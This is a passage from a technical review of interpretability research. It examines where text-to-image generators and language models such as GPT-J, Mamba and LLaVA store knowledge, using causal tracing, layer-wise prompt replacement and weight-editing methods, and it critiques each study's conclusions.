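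These results are compatible with a single causal state if the first attention layer only has to supply the word. The later layers can then develop it, over fewer layers for a kangaroo than for a dik-dik. The results are harder to reconcile with the idea that the encoder's knowledge of a concept is complete after the first attention layer.

However, the clearest evidence of gradual retrieval comes from DeepFloyd's T5, which has no single causal state. In Stable Diffusion's CLIP encoder, the first meaningful image already looked much like the final animal, and later layers mostly refined it. *Intermediate Text Representation Guided Text-to-Image Generation for Enhancing One-and-Only Alignment* (2026) also found rapid early change in the encoder of Stable Diffusion 2.1. For a caption about a planet with a purple ocean, the vectors became similar to the final ones within the first few layers,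 and their similarity changed little after that. This is only one caption, but it is possible that CLIP does more of its processing in early layers than T5 does.

### Encoders in current generators

The single state appeared in a generator that relies on one CLIP encoder, a setup that is rare among newer generators. Stable Diffusion 3 combines two CLIP encoders with T5. FLUX.1 takes a vector for each token from T5 but only one summary vector for the whole caption from CLIP, so CLIP's state at a word's position cannot affect the image directly. FLUX.2 Klein uses the language model Qwen3, and Qwen-Image uses the vision-language model Qwen2.5-VL.

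When the text encoder is a language model, the caption's vectors can be taken from any of its layers. *A Comprehensive Study of Decoder-Only LLMs for Text-to-Image Generation* (2025) compared different layers of Mistral-7B. Layer 15 gave better results than the first layer or either of the last two, possibly because the last layers specialize in predicting the next token. T5 still did better than any single layer of Mistral. If a generator uses vectors from a middle layer, later layers don't affect the picture, so a trace should stop at that middle layer.

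Wang and colleagues applied Diffusion Lens to five generators, including several recent ones, and recorded when a detector first found the object named in a simile. They expressed this as a share of the encoder's depth, from 0 for the first layer to 1 for the last:

| Encoder examined | Generator | Average first appearance |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP, used with T5 | FLUX.1 | 0.08 |
| CLIP, used with another CLIP and T5 | Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 0.08 and 0.15 |
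| T5, used with CLIP | FLUX.1, Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 0.17 to 0.20 |
| CLIP alone | Dreamlike | 0.37 |
| T5 alone | PixArt | 0.54 |
| Language model alone | Qwen-Image | 0.68 |

CLIP seems to represent objects much earlier than a language model does. But with both CLIP and T5, the object appears much earlier when the generator has other encoders. If the other encoders still supplied their finished vectors while Wang and colleagues varied one encoder, the object may have appeared early because another encoder had already described it. The three generators with a single encoder avoid this problem, and in them the object appears well after the first layer.

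How the two networks divide the work may be changing too. In *Text-to-Image Models Need Less from Text Encoders Than You Think*, Spingarn, Cohen and colleagues (2026) removed context by replacing each word's final vector with the word's average vector at the same position in unrelated sentences. For the prompt "a red cube", the image generator would then receive an average "red" vector and an average "cube" vector, with nothing in either to connect them.

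A vision-language model judged the resulting images from Stable Diffusion 3, FLUX.1 and FLUX.2 to be no worse than the normal ones in at least 65% of cases on most benchmarks. The denoising network can apparently infer many relations between words by itself. The rate was lower for longer captions, at 42% to 57%, and for captions that asked for written text in the picture.

Older models failed almost completely, with Stable Diffusion 2.1 reaching 0.2% and SD-XL 4%. Spingarn and colleagues attribute this to the models' denoising networks, which are UNets, an older design, rather than transformers. When they gave both designs the same T5 encoder on an artificial task, the transformer reached 68% and the UNet 26%, so the design matters. But their method also fills the padding positions with vectors from an empty caption. The experiment with hidden words showed that those positions help carry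 the caption's content in the CLIP encoder of Stable Diffusion 1.4, so replacing their vectors may have contributed to the failure.

Averaging a word's vectors removes the information the word gains from its sentence, but not the information the encoder stores about the word itself. The vectors averaged for "dik-dik" have passed through every layer, so their average could contain the information that a dik-dik is a small antelope. An encoder may therefore recall facts about individual words even when the denoising network hardly uses the context the encoder adds from the sentence. To find where this recall happens, an experimenter could take a generator whose only text encoder is a language model, corrupt rare names in its prompts, and restore windows of attention or MLP outputs at all the tokens that can attend to the name.

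## Tracing the denoising network: UNets and diffusion transformers

In Stable Diffusion's text encoder, only one layer could restore a missing object or style to the image. Basu and colleagues found many layers in the denoising network that could do this, and concluded that the network's visual knowledge is distributed. Basu, Rezaei and colleagues later found that giving a few adjacent layers a different caption was enough to change a style or an object. Both findings can be right, because the first experiment tests whether a layer can restore an attribute, and the second tests whether the attribute depends on the text the layer receives.

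### The layers of a UNet

The denoising network in Stable Diffusion 1.4 is a UNet. Its input is the noisy latent, a grid of vectors. The down blocks reduce the grid's resolution in stages, the middle block processes the grid at its lowest resolution, and the up blocks return it to its original size. Skip connections carry intermediate results from the down blocks directly to the up blocks, so fine detail doesn't have to pass through the middle block.

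Basu and colleagues traced 70 layers of four types:

| Layer type | What it does | Down | Middle | Up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Residual | combines each cell of the grid with its neighbors | 8 | 2 | 12 |
| Self-attention | moves information between distant cells | 6 | 1 | 9 |
| Cross-attention | adds information from the caption | 6 | 1 | 9 |
| Feed-forward | processes each cell separately, like an MLP | 6 | 1 | 9 |

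Only the cross-attention layers receive the caption. Their queries come from the picture, and their keys and values come from the text:

Q = h W_Q, K = c W_K, V = c W_V

Here h is the current representation of the picture, c is the text encoder's output, and the W matrices are learned weights. The match between a cell's query and a token's key sets how much of that token's value the layer adds to the cell. The encoder output c is the same across all 16 cross-attention layers and all denoising steps.

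### Restoring one layer at every step

Basu and colleagues added noise to the caption, as they had for the encoder. In the restored run, they replaced the output of one UNet layer with its clean activation at every denoising step. This is a much larger intervention than restoring a vector in GPT-2 XL, because it replaces a whole grid of vectors at each step, or 50 times in a 50-step run.

The layers that passed the CLIPScore threshold were spread across the network but denser in the up blocks. They also differed between attributes. Restoring the first self-attention layer brought back style but not objects, colors or actions. Restoring the cross-attention layer in the middle block brought back only actions. Basu and colleagues brought back objects by restoring a residual layer in the second down block, and colors by restoring a feed-forward layer in the same block.

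They wrote that cross-attention layers, to their surprise, are not causally important and that the residual and self-attention layers store a significant amount of the knowledge, although their own result for actions is an exception.

The up blocks have an advantage in this test. Many cross-attention layers still add information from the noisy caption after a restored layer in a down block, but few do after one near the end of the up blocks. Late layers in BLIP's question encoder had the same advantage.

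Basu and colleagues also replaced the embedding of the entire caption with noise. Restoring the residual layer in the second down block still produced the right object, and they inferred that some activations let the network bypass the caption completely. However, they added this noise only in the cross-attention layers after the restored one, so the few layers before it could still receive the intact caption and pass their results to the up blocks through skip connections. The test therefore doesn't show a complete bypass, but the restored activation must have supplied much of what the network needed to draw the object.

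Basu, Rezaei and colleagues repeated the trace in newer text-to-image models. Stable Diffusion 2.1 again had causal layers in many places. In SD-XL, only about 5% of the layers were causal, and in DeepFloyd none had a strong effect. They concluded that causal tracing fails to pinpoint knowledge in these models.

For SD-XL, the network's size may be part of the reason. It has 70 cross-attention layers, more than four times as many as Stable Diffusion 1.4, so restoring one leaves many more that still bring in corrupted text. Restoring windows of adjacent layers, as Meng and colleagues did in GPT-2 XL, would show whether the effect is absent or just too small to detect in a single layer.

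### Many stores or many entry points

Each causal layer could restore the attribute by itself. If each layer stored a different part of Van Gogh's style, restoring one shouldn't bring back the whole style. The result makes more sense if every causal layer holds a complete copy, or if restoring any of them returns the same information to the computation.

The second, simpler explanation is that the same information passes through many layers, as it does in the hidden states of a GPT model, and an experimenter can restore it at any of them.

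It could also explain why residual layers did better than cross-attention layers. A residual layer adds the result of its computation to its input. If the restored output includes that input, it contains everything that has reached this point along the UNet's main path. Restoring it is then like restoring the residual stream in a transformer, whereas restoring a cross-attention layer replaces only one of the terms added to the main path.

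The clean activations also carry information about the clean picture. Partway through denoising, the latent already shows the rough shape of an apple, and activations computed from it reflect its shape and position. Copying them into the corrupted run at every step pushes that run towards the same picture, regardless of the caption. This may be why the object returned even when most cross-attention layers received only noise.

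An experimenter could test this by saving the clean activations from a run with different starting noise, so that the apple appears elsewhere in the picture. If the apple appeared in that same place in the restored run, the activations would have carried the picture and not just the concept. Restoring the layer only in the first few steps, before the clean picture takes shape, would also limit how much of it the activations could carry.

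Until someone runs such tests, many entry points explain the causal layers at least as well as many stores do.

### Giving a few layers a different caption

Basu, Rezaei and colleagues developed another method, LocoGen, which changes the text instead of copying activations. A few adjacent cross-attention layers receive a different caption at every step, while all the others receive the original one. In the chosen layers, the keys and values become:

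K = c′ W_K, V = c′ W_V

Here c′ is the text encoder's output for the other caption. For example, most layers might receive "a house in the style of Van Gogh" while two receive "a painting". If the house loses the Van Gogh style, those two layers control style. LocoGen adds no noise and copies nothing from another picture.

Testing every combination of layers would take too long. There are more than 12 million ways to choose five of SD-XL's 70 cross-attention layers, but only 66 ways to choose five adjacent ones. LocoGen therefore tests only adjacent layers. For a window of m layers in a network with M cross-attention layers, the search works as follows:

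1. Write captions that contain the attribute, and matching captions that remove or change it.
2. For each of the M − m + 1 possible windows, generate images in which only that window receives the changed captions.
3. For styles and objects, choose the window whose images have the lowest average CLIPScore with the original captions. For facts, such as who the British monarch is, choose the window with the highest average CLIPScore with the changed captions.
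4. Repeat this for different values of m, and keep the smallest one for which the best window passes a threshold.

In practice, they chose a window of two layers for Stable Diffusion 1.5, then tried windows covering a similar share of the layers in the other generators. The table gives the first layer of each window:

| Generator | Style | Objects | Facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 8 | 6 | 6 |
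| OpenJourney | 8 | 6 | 6 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 8 | 8 | 7 |
| SD-XL | 45 | 15 | 45 |
| DeepFloyd | depends on the prompt | depends on the prompt | depends on the prompt |

Cross-attention layer 6 of Stable Diffusion 1.5, counting from 1, is the last one in the down blocks. Layer 7 is the one in the middle block, and layers 8 and 9 are the first two in the up blocks. All four work on small grids, where each cell covers a large part of the picture.

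OpenJourney is a version of Stable Diffusion fine-tuned on images from another generator, Midjourney. Its locations match those of Stable Diffusion 1.5, so Basu, Rezaei and colleagues suggest that the locations depend more on architecture than on training data. But OpenJourney started from Stable Diffusion's weights, so it could have inherited the locations. A model with the same architecture, trained from scratch on other data, would be a better test.

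In DeepFloyd, the location varied even within one kind of attribute. Van Gogh's style depended on a window starting at layer 12, and Monet's on one starting at layer 16. The window started at layer 12 for the US president and at layer 6 for the British monarch. This variation might also help explain why the trace found no strong causal layer in DeepFloyd, since averaging scores over many prompts can hide an important layer that differs from prompt to prompt.

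Five people checked the results for the other four generators. They compared 132 pairs of images, each consisting of a normal image and one in which the chosen layers had received another caption, and rated the change in the attribute from 1 (none) to 5 (complete). Basu, Rezaei and colleagues report a verification rate of 92.58%, but this counts every rating above 1, including those for slight changes. The full ratings show large differences between attributes:

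| Attribute | Above 1 | At least 3 | At least 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facts | 100% | 95.8% | 86.7% | 59.2% |
| Objects | 92.2% | 81.1% | 62.2% | 39.4% |
| Style | 90.3% | 63.6% | 37.5% | 13.9% |

The chosen layers therefore clearly affect style but rarely control all of it. They make up only a small share of the network, so the remaining layers, which still received the artist's name, may have supplied the rest of the style.

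Basu, Rezaei and colleagues narrowed the search further, to individual neurons in Stable Diffusion 1.5. Within the layers that control style, they ranked the 1,280 neurons in the keys and values by how much their activity differed between captions with and without an artist's name. Switching off the top 50 or 100 removed much of the style. Switching off more removed more of it but also lowered image quality, possibly because the same neurons carry other attributes.

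LocoGen finds where text about an attribute affects the picture, but the model may store its knowledge of that attribute, such as what Van Gogh's paintings look like, somewhere else. The matrices W_K and W_V might turn his name into something like a description of his brushstrokes, or they might pass on the name for later layers to interpret. Basu, Rezaei and colleagues tested separately whether these matrices store the knowledge, by editing them with a method called LocoEdit.

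The experiments on facts are even further from a test of recall. The picture of the British monarch was changed by giving the chosen layers the caption "Prince Charles", which supplies the answer. The result shows which layers control whom the network draws, but not which part of the generator connects the words "British monarch" with a particular person.

### Why cross-attention gave opposite results

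Suppose Van Gogh's style appears only if layers 8 and 9 both receive usable text about it. In the restoration experiment, returning just one of these layers to its clean state doesn't bring the style back, because the other still receives noise, so both layers look unimportant. In LocoGen, giving either layer the caption "a painting" removes the style, so both look decisive. A later residual layer contains the combined result of layers 8 and 9, and restoring it could bring back the style even if that layer never processes text.

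The two experiments also differ in the text that the other layers receive. When one of the 16 cross-attention layers is restored, the other 15 still add information from the noisy caption. In LocoGen, 14 layers receive the right caption, and replacing it in the other two is enough to weaken or remove the style. Restoration therefore tests whether one layer is sufficient when the others receive corrupted text, while replacement tests whether a window of layers is necessary when the others receive the right text.

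Reversing LocoGen would make the comparison fairer. Layers 8 and 9 would receive the clean caption, and every other cross-attention layer would receive a noisy one. If the style returned, these two layers would be sufficient as well as necessary for producing it.

Staniszewski, Cywiński and colleagues (2025), in *Precise Parameter Localization for Textual Generation in Diffusion Models*, came close to testing both at once. They studied which layers control the words in a picture, using prompts such as "A sign that says" followed by a word. They ran each generator on two prompts that differed only in that word, saved the prompt's keys and values from one run, and copied them into the other run one layer at a time. They then used a text-recognition program to read the picture and scored how well the characters matched each word, from 0 to 1.

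| Generator | Layers with the largest effect | Match with original word | Match with new word |
|---|---|---|---|
| SD-XL | 55, 56 and 57 of 70 | 0.354 → 0.194 | 0.206 → 0.324 |
| DeepFloyd | 17 of 22 | 0.554 → 0.260 | 0.244 → 0.475 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | 10 of 24 | 0.544 → 0.266 | 0.231 → 0.333 |

The new word's score starts above zero because different words share letters. Assuming a complete switch would raise this score to the original word's starting value, copying the chosen layers' text achieved about 80% of the switch in SD-XL and 75% in DeepFloyd, but only a third in Stable Diffusion 3. There, the intervention mostly removed the old word without reliably producing the new one, so layer 10 seems more necessary than sufficient.

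Staniszewski and colleagues also copied text from prompts that described both a different scene and a different word. The picture still matched the original scene better, so these layers seem to affect the word more than the rest of the picture. The chosen layers help determine which word appears, but other layers must still draw the letters, so the claim that less than 1% of each model's parameters influence written text is too strong.

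In DeepFloyd, written words had a consistent location, unlike styles and facts. This may be because the prompts for written words all asked for the same kind of content, whereas "style" covers painters whose works have little in common.

### How diffusion transformers use the caption

Many newer generators replace the UNet with a diffusion transformer, which cuts the latent into patches, turns each patch into a token and processes the tokens in a stack of similar blocks. Some diffusion transformers, such as PixArt-α, still use cross-attention and give every block the same caption vectors. Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX use joint attention, in which text tokens and image tokens attend to each other. Shin, Hwang and colleagues (2025) explain in *Exploring Multimodal Diffusion Transformers for Enhanced Prompt-based Image Editing* that information then flows in both directions, so the text vectors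 change as they pass through the network.

This makes LocoGen difficult to apply, because a joint-attention block normally receives text vectors that all the earlier blocks have updated, not the encoder's original output. Staniszewski and colleagues solved this by taking the replacement keys and values from the same layer in another run. But at that layer, the text vectors have also attended to the other run's picture, so copying them may bring in parts of it. Clean activations in the UNet have the same problem.

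The caption also has a second route into these networks. *Generative Models* (2026) describes how Stable Diffusion 3 compresses the caption into a single vector y and combines it with the step number t:

m = MLP(t) + MLP(y)

The vector m adjusts the computation in every block. FLUX uses its CLIP summary vector in a similar way, according to *SHIFT* (2026). If an experimenter replaces only the text tokens, the summary vector can still carry some information from the original caption. An attribute that survives the replacement may therefore depend on that vector rather than on the text tokens in other blocks.

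### Ranking the blocks of a diffusion transformer

*Localizing Knowledge in Diffusion Transformers* (Zarei, Basu and colleagues, 2025) introduces a method that doesn't require testing every window. It uses attention contributions, which Basu and colleagues had measured in LLaVA to follow information from the image. Here, the contribution is the length of the vector that a text token adds to an image token in one block.

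In the prompt "the Batman walking through a desert", they calculate this for the tokens that name Batman, average it over all image tokens, and then average over many prompts and random seeds. They select the K blocks with the highest averages.

Because attention contributions aren't interventions, Zarei and colleagues check the selected blocks by giving them a neutral prompt, such as "a character walking through a desert", while the other blocks receive the original prompt. In PixArt-α and SANA, they replace the input to cross-attention. In FLUX, they run both prompts and copy the text vectors from the neutral run into the selected blocks.

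They built a dataset called LocK, in which every named style, character or other target appears in many different prompts:

| Category | Targets | Prompts for ranking, per target | Prompts for testing, per target | Total prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artistic styles | 1,108 | 20 | 30 | 55,400 |
| Copyrighted characters | 31 | 20 | 30 | 1,550 |
| Unsafe content | 50 | 10 | 20 | 1,500 |
| Celebrities | 30 | 20 | 25 | 1,350 |
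| Places | 20 | 10 | 20 | 600 |
| Animals | 40 | 20 | 30 | 2,000 |

The artists came from the WikiArt website, and GPT-4o generated the targets in the other categories. Styles make up 89% of the prompts, so the evidence is much broader for them than for places or celebrities. To judge whether a target was still in the picture, Zarei and colleagues used CLIP similarity and asked LLaVA. For styles, they relied on CSD, which compares artistic styles.

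The selected blocks were most concentrated in SANA, which has 10 blocks in Zarei and colleagues' setup, and more spread out in PixArt-α, which has 28. In FLUX, which has 57, replacing the prompt in only two blocks noticeably weakened copyrighted characters. Places and celebrities also faded quickly as the researchers replaced the prompt in more blocks, but animals persisted longer.

The number of blocks needed also varied by artist. In PixArt-α, four blocks were enough to remove about 80% of the styles, while Picasso's typically needed six to eight and Van Gogh's about 12. Zarei and colleagues gave GPT-4o the groups of artists and asked whether they had anything in common. Its output included the hypothesis that simple, abstract styles need fewer blocks than detailed, textured ones. This is plausible, but it was generated to fit those groups, so it needs testing on new artists.

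The result for FLUX may exaggerate how concentrated the knowledge is. In PixArt-α, each block receives the caption separately, so a neutral prompt directly affects only the chosen blocks. In FLUX, the text vectors normally pass from one block to the next, so the neutral text will also reach later blocks unless the experimenter restores the original text after a chosen block. Replacing the text in two early blocks could then remove a character's name from most of the network. But this wouldn't explain why animals persisted longer than characters.

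Zarei and colleagues compared their ranking with an exhaustive search in PixArt-α. They tried all 28 windows of six adjacent blocks, including windows that wrapped around from the last block to the first:

| Method | CLIP similarity to the style | CSD score |
|---|---|---|
| Original prompt in every block | 0.2255 | 0.8481 |
| Best of 28 windows | 0.2023 | 0.7669 |
| Six highest-ranked blocks | 0.2061 | 0.7781 |

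The ranking achieved about 85% of the best window's effect and was about 28 times faster. But a perfect ranking would do at least as well as the best window, because the ranked blocks don't have to be adjacent. Attention contribution is therefore a useful shortcut, but it doesn't reliably identify the most important blocks. It also doesn't show how many blocks a target needs, so Zarei and colleagues still have to find that number by replacing prompts and scoring the resulting images.

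### Training only the selected blocks

Zarei and colleagues then used the ranking to decide which blocks of PixArt-α to fine-tune. They first applied it to DreamBooth, a method that teaches a generator to draw a new subject, such as a particular dog, from three to five photos. They ranked the blocks for the general class "dog" and trained only the top nine of 28.

Compared with training every block, this produced images that followed the prompts more closely. The model also remained better at drawing related subjects, such as other breeds of dog, and its general image quality declined less. Training was faster and used less memory.

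The second application was unlearning, which removes a model's ability to draw something. For each of 30 artists, they trained five blocks to treat prompts naming the artist's style as prompts for an ordinary painting. This removed the style about as well as training the whole model did, and better preserved other styles and general image quality. Training was 15 to 20% faster and used about 30% less memory.

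These are practical gains, but they are weak evidence that the chosen blocks store the knowledge. Training fewer blocks leaves more of the model unchanged, which should help preserve its other abilities whichever blocks are chosen. Both applications used full-model training as the baseline. A comparison with nine or five random blocks would show how much of the benefit comes from the ranking.

### Later interventions in joint-attention models

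*TexTailor* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, FLUX.1-dev and Qwen-Image one block at a time, using 633 prompts about colors, shapes and spatial relations. For each block, it separately tested removing the block, setting its text vectors to zero and doubling them. A vision-language model then answered questions about the resulting images.

Removing a middle block usually did little harm, while removing one of the first or last blocks did much more. Block 18 in FLUX.1 was an exception. FLUX.1 has 19 double-stream blocks, which use separate weights for text and image tokens, followed by 38 single-stream blocks, which use the same weights for both. Counting from 0, block 18 is the last double-stream block, and Li and colleagues suggest that this boundary may explain its importance.

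Setting the text vectors to zero did more damage than removing the block, especially in about the first 20 blocks. In later blocks, zeroing them had less effect on whether the image matched the prompt. Li and colleagues infer that earlier blocks establish the content and later blocks refine the details. Qwen-Image was more robust, and changes to its first and last few blocks did most of the damage.

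Removing a block's text does more harm than removing the whole block, possibly because zeroing the text vectors also deprives the following blocks of most of the caption. When the whole block is removed, the vectors can skip it and reach the next one unchanged. Zeroing the text in an early block would then affect nearly the whole network, while zeroing it in a late block would affect only the last few blocks. This could produce the difference between early and late blocks even if all of them used the text equally.

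Doubling the text vectors avoids this loss of information, and in some blocks it improved the results. Li and colleagues developed this into a method that strengthens selected words in selected blocks. It raised Stable Diffusion 3.5's score on GenEval, a test of how well images match their prompts, from 66.4% to 71.6%. The gain shows that the selected blocks have some useful influence on the content, but not that they store it.

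*Vision-Language Binding in In-Context Image Generation* (2026) examines text vectors in FLUX.2, a model that can combine a prompt with reference pictures. One of its methods copies the text vectors after a chosen block into a run with an empty prompt and no reference picture, then generates an image from them. Toker and colleagues similarly generated images from intermediate layers of a text encoder. Using the FLUX.2 method on a prompt such as "the British monarch" could show how far into the denoising network the text vectors first produce a recognizable person.

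In *DifFRACT*, Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov (2026) came closer to the component that Meng and colleagues singled out in GPT models by studying the MLPs in the double-stream blocks of FLUX.1-schnell. They used transcoders, networks trained to reproduce an MLP's output through separate, more interpretable features, and then mapped how these features influence one another. One test concerned color priors, a model's tendency to give an object its usual color.

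Changing a group of features chosen from this map corrected the color more often than changing the target feature alone. It also destroyed the object less often than changing features that merely tended to be active together. FLUX.1-dev gave similar results, and Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium showed the same tendency.

The model learned to associate objects with their usual colors in training, so this experiment is closer to factual recall than most work on image generators. It suggests that MLP features help express such associations. But Mazur and colleagues built transcoders only for the MLPs, so their results can't show whether the MLPs matter more than attention, or whether the MLPs supply the usual color or only pass it on from the text encoder.

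## Editing weights at the traced location as a test of storage

A trace leaves the weights unchanged, so it can't show whether a particular matrix stores an association. Editing the matrix is a more direct test. If the MLP in layer 6 stores the fact that the Space Needle is in Seattle, editing its weights should be able to change the model's answer about the Space Needle's location, and a similar edit to a layer that doesn't store the fact should fail.

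The second prediction is more demanding, because a successful edit at the traced location is weak evidence of storage there if edits work just as well elsewhere. Several of the tracing studies also edited weights and reported success, but few tested other locations thoroughly.

### A matrix as a memory

Editing methods treat a weight matrix as a memory that maps keys to values. The key k is the vector that enters the matrix at a chosen token, such as the last token of "Space Needle". The value v is the vector that should come out. To make an edit, the experimenter picks a new value for the key, then looks for weights W that produce it while staying close to the original weights W′:

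minimize Σ ‖Wk − v‖² + λ‖W − W′‖²

The sum covers every key-value pair in the edit, and λ sets the penalty for moving away from W′. This problem has an exact solution:

W = (λW′ + Σ v kᵀ)(λI + Σ k kᵀ)⁻¹

I is the identity matrix, which leaves every vector unchanged, and v kᵀ is the matrix whose entry in row i and column j is v(i) times k(j).

For example, let W′ be the 2×2 identity matrix, and suppose we want the edited matrix W to map k = (1, 0) to v = (0, 1), with λ = 0.1. The first bracket is the matrix with rows (0.1, 0) and (1, 0.1), and the second has rows (1.1, 0) and (0, 0.1). Multiplying the first by the inverse of the second gives W, whose rows are about (0.09, 0) and (0.91, 1). W maps (1, 0) to about (0.09, 0.91), which is close to the target.

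It also leaves (0, 1) unchanged, because that vector is perpendicular to k. Other inputs change in proportion to their overlap with k. The vector (0.6, 0.8), which W′ left unchanged, now comes out as about (0.05, 1.35). An edit therefore carries over to a reworded prompt if the rewording produces a similar key, and it has little or no effect on other subjects if their keys point in other directions.

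Meng and colleagues edited GPT models with a related method, Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), which changes one fact at a time. ROME uses gradient descent to find an output v that makes the model give the new answer, and it uses statistics about other subjects' keys to limit side effects.

Neither method requires W′ to have stored the old fact. The formula can assign a new value to a key in any matrix, and the edit succeeds if the later layers turn that value into the new answer. An edit in layer 6 could make the model answer "Rome" even if layer 17 had supplied "Seattle" before the edit and still stored it.

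### In GPT-J, the trace doesn't predict where an edit works

ROME edits layer 6 of GPT-J by default, a choice based on traces averaged over many facts. An average doesn't show whether the trace of one fact predicts the best place to edit that fact. Hase and colleagues tested this on 652 facts from CounterFact that GPT-J completed correctly.

They traced each fact by restoring MLP outputs five layers at a time and took the strongest effect at any token as the score for that layer. They then edited the fact with ROME at nine different layers, from the first to the 28th and last, and measured how far the edit raised the probability of a new, false answer:

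rewrite score = (P(after) − P(before)) / (1 − P(before))

An edit that raises the new answer from 0.02 to 0.51 scores 0.50, half of the possible improvement.

At layer 6, the correlation between a fact's tracing effect and the success of editing it was −0.13, and in most other layers it was close to zero. The correlation should be positive if edits work best where a fact is stored and the trace finds that place. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in rewrite scores, the tracing effect alone explained 1.6%, and the two together explained 94.8%.

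Nearly all the edits worked, with an average rewrite score of 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every other tested layer except the last. So there was little variation within a layer for the trace to predict, and the 94.7% probably reflects mainly the difference between the last layer and the rest. But the high scores are the main evidence against the storage argument, under which edits away from the stored fact should fail. Many facts had their strongest tracing effects in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20, outside the range that ROME and its successor MEMIT usually edit, and edits within that range still changed them. Hase and colleagues report the same lack of a relationship for other editing methods, scores, models and datasets.

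They also tried four other editing tasks, including erasing a fact and amplifying it. The trace was most useful in Fact Forcing, where the edit must make the model give the correct answer even though the subject's embeddings contain noise, as they do in a trace. Even here, editing an early to middle layer for every fact worked better than following the individual traces.

Tracing and editing therefore seem to measure different things. Tracing finds states that can restore an answer after the input is damaged, while an ordinary edit has to override an answer that the model can still compute. The editing studies on Mamba, vision-language models and image generators at most compare average success across layers, and none repeats the fact-by-fact test.

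### Mamba: the right layers, but not only the right component

Sen Sharma and colleagues applied ROME to the three matrices in Mamba-2.8b's blocks, one matrix and one layer at a time. They used the first 2,000 cases in CounterFact. For a prompt such as "Emmanuel Macron is the President of", the edit replaces France with another answer, such as England. They calculated three scores:

- **Efficacy** is the share of edits after which the model gives England a higher probability than France.
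- **Generalization** is the same measure for reworded prompts.
- **Specificity** is the share of prompts about similar subjects where the correct answer remains more likely than the new one. Joe Biden, for example, should still be president of the United States.

The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, which falls sharply if any one is low. Scores of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.5 have an ordinary average of 0.80 but a harmonic mean of 0.73. Efficacy is a lenient measure, since an edit counts as effective even if England ends up with a probability of 2% and France with 1%.

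| Matrix edited | Where its output goes | Result |
|---|---|---|
| W_a | Conv + SSM path | high scores in many early to middle layers, but poor generalization in the earliest |
| W_g | gate | high scores in many early to middle layers, with sudden drops at some middle layers and a decline after about layer 43 |
| W_o | residual stream | best overall score and generalization, with a decline after about layer 43 |

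The layers where editing works broadly match the traces, in which the subject's last token stopped mattering after layer 46. But they could match even if the edited layers stored nothing. Once Mamba has moved the subject information to the end of the prompt, an edit at the subject's last token is too late to affect the answer, wherever the model stored the fact.

Tracing and editing agree less well on components. Sen Sharma and colleagues point out that, before running the edits, one could have argued for W_g as the best target because the gate, like MLPs, had its largest effect at the subject's last token. Restoring the gate had recovered almost nothing, yet editing W_g still inserted new facts at many layers. As in GPT-J, a weak restoration effect did not prevent editing.

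W_o did best, which Sen Sharma and colleagues connect with the strong effect of restoring the block's output. W_o may also be the easiest of the three matrices to control. Its output goes straight into the residual stream, so ROME can add whatever vector is most useful. A new value for W_g has to pass through the SiLU function, multiplication by s, and W_o before it reaches the residual stream. An edit to W_a has to pass through the convolution and the state-space memory as well.

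The scores also don't show what information an edit changes in the model. They cover prompts that start from the edited subject and prompts about similar subjects, but not the reverse prompt, "The president of France is". If the model still answered "Emmanuel Macron", the edit would have changed what the model outputs after his name without changing its information about France.

### LLaVA: inserting answers the model didn't have

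In the rewording trace, early MLPs at words such as "this building" had the strongest effects. Basu, Grayson and colleagues tested this location with MultEdit, an editing method that changes the second matrix of one MLP in LLaVA-7B.

The key is the vector that enters this matrix at the last word of the visual constraint, such as "building". Like ROME, MultEdit uses gradient descent to find a value that makes the correct answer more likely. It then applies the formula above with λ = 0.01. Editing layer 2 worked best among layers 0 to 5.

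MultEdit was first tested on correcting LLaVA's wrong answers to about 450 questions from Multimodal Known, mostly about well-known people, places and companies. The average probability of the correct answer rose from 0.07 to 0.82, and was 0.76 when a language model had reworded the question. Accuracy on unrelated questions fell by 1.5%. MultEdit did better on all three measures than two versions of fine-tuning.

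A second set of questions was about rare landmarks, such as which country a pictured lake or house is in. After the edit, the correct answer had an average probability of 0.83, or 0.79 when the questions were reworded. Accuracy on unrelated questions fell by 1.4%.

Editing an early MLP worked better than editing a middle or late one, as the trace would suggest. But editing the middle and late layers also had a substantial effect, which Basu, Grayson and colleagues note is similar to what Hase and colleagues found. The comparison supports early layers as a good place to edit, but doesn't show that only they can store the answer.

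It is even harder to tell where LLaVA stored these facts before the edit, because the model had answered every question in the first set wrongly and the second set covered landmarks known to be difficult for vision-language models. In many cases, LLaVA may not have stored a correct association at all. In others, the language model may have stored the fact but recognized the picture too late to use it, a problem MultEdit would bypass by supplying the answer directly. In either case, the edit shows that an early MLP can insert an answer.

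The test of side effects also didn't check what happens when the question stays the same and the photo changes, because it used questions from OK-VQA and the film set. Suppose an edit makes LLaVA answer that the Space Needle is in Seattle. If the key at "building" in layer 2 barely depends on the photo, then asking the same question about a photo of the Eiffel Tower will produce nearly the same key, and LLaVA may answer that the Eiffel Tower is in Seattle too.

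The edit may well have attached "Seattle" to the phrase "this building" rather than to the pictured building, because other experiments on LLaVA suggest that much of the image information reaches the question's tokens only after the first few layers. Asking the edited question about twenty other buildings would settle this. If the other answers stayed correct, the key must identify the pictured building, which would be evidence for the early-storage account. If they all changed to "Seattle", the edit would have attached the city to the phrase.

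### Stable Diffusion's text encoder: the closest match

Tracing and editing agree best in the text encoder of Stable Diffusion, where only the first attention layer could restore missing content. Basu, Zhao and colleagues built DiffQuickFix to edit this layer by changing W_out, the matrix that produces the layer's output.

To replace the Eiffel Tower with the Taj Mahal, DiffQuickFix uses the vector that enters W_out at the last token of "Eiffel Tower" as the key. The value is the original W_out's output for "Taj Mahal", so the method doesn't have to search for one. The formula then gives the new weights in under a second, about 1,000 times faster than the fine-tuning methods the researchers compared it with.

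They tested it on artistic styles, on objects such as the robot R2D2, and on facts such as who the British monarch is. They also applied the edit to the attention layers of the other 11 blocks. Only the edit at layer 0 lowered the CLIPScore between the images and the original concept. After the other edits, the model kept generating the original concept.

For facts, the average CLIPScore between the images and the outdated answer fell from 0.28 to 0.23, and the score with the correct answer rose from 0.22 to 0.29. DiffQuickFix also removed the styles of 50 artists at once, which lowered the CLIPScore between the images and the artists' names from 0.29 to 0.21. In separate tests, removing one concept left the scores of others, such as Monet's style, almost unchanged.

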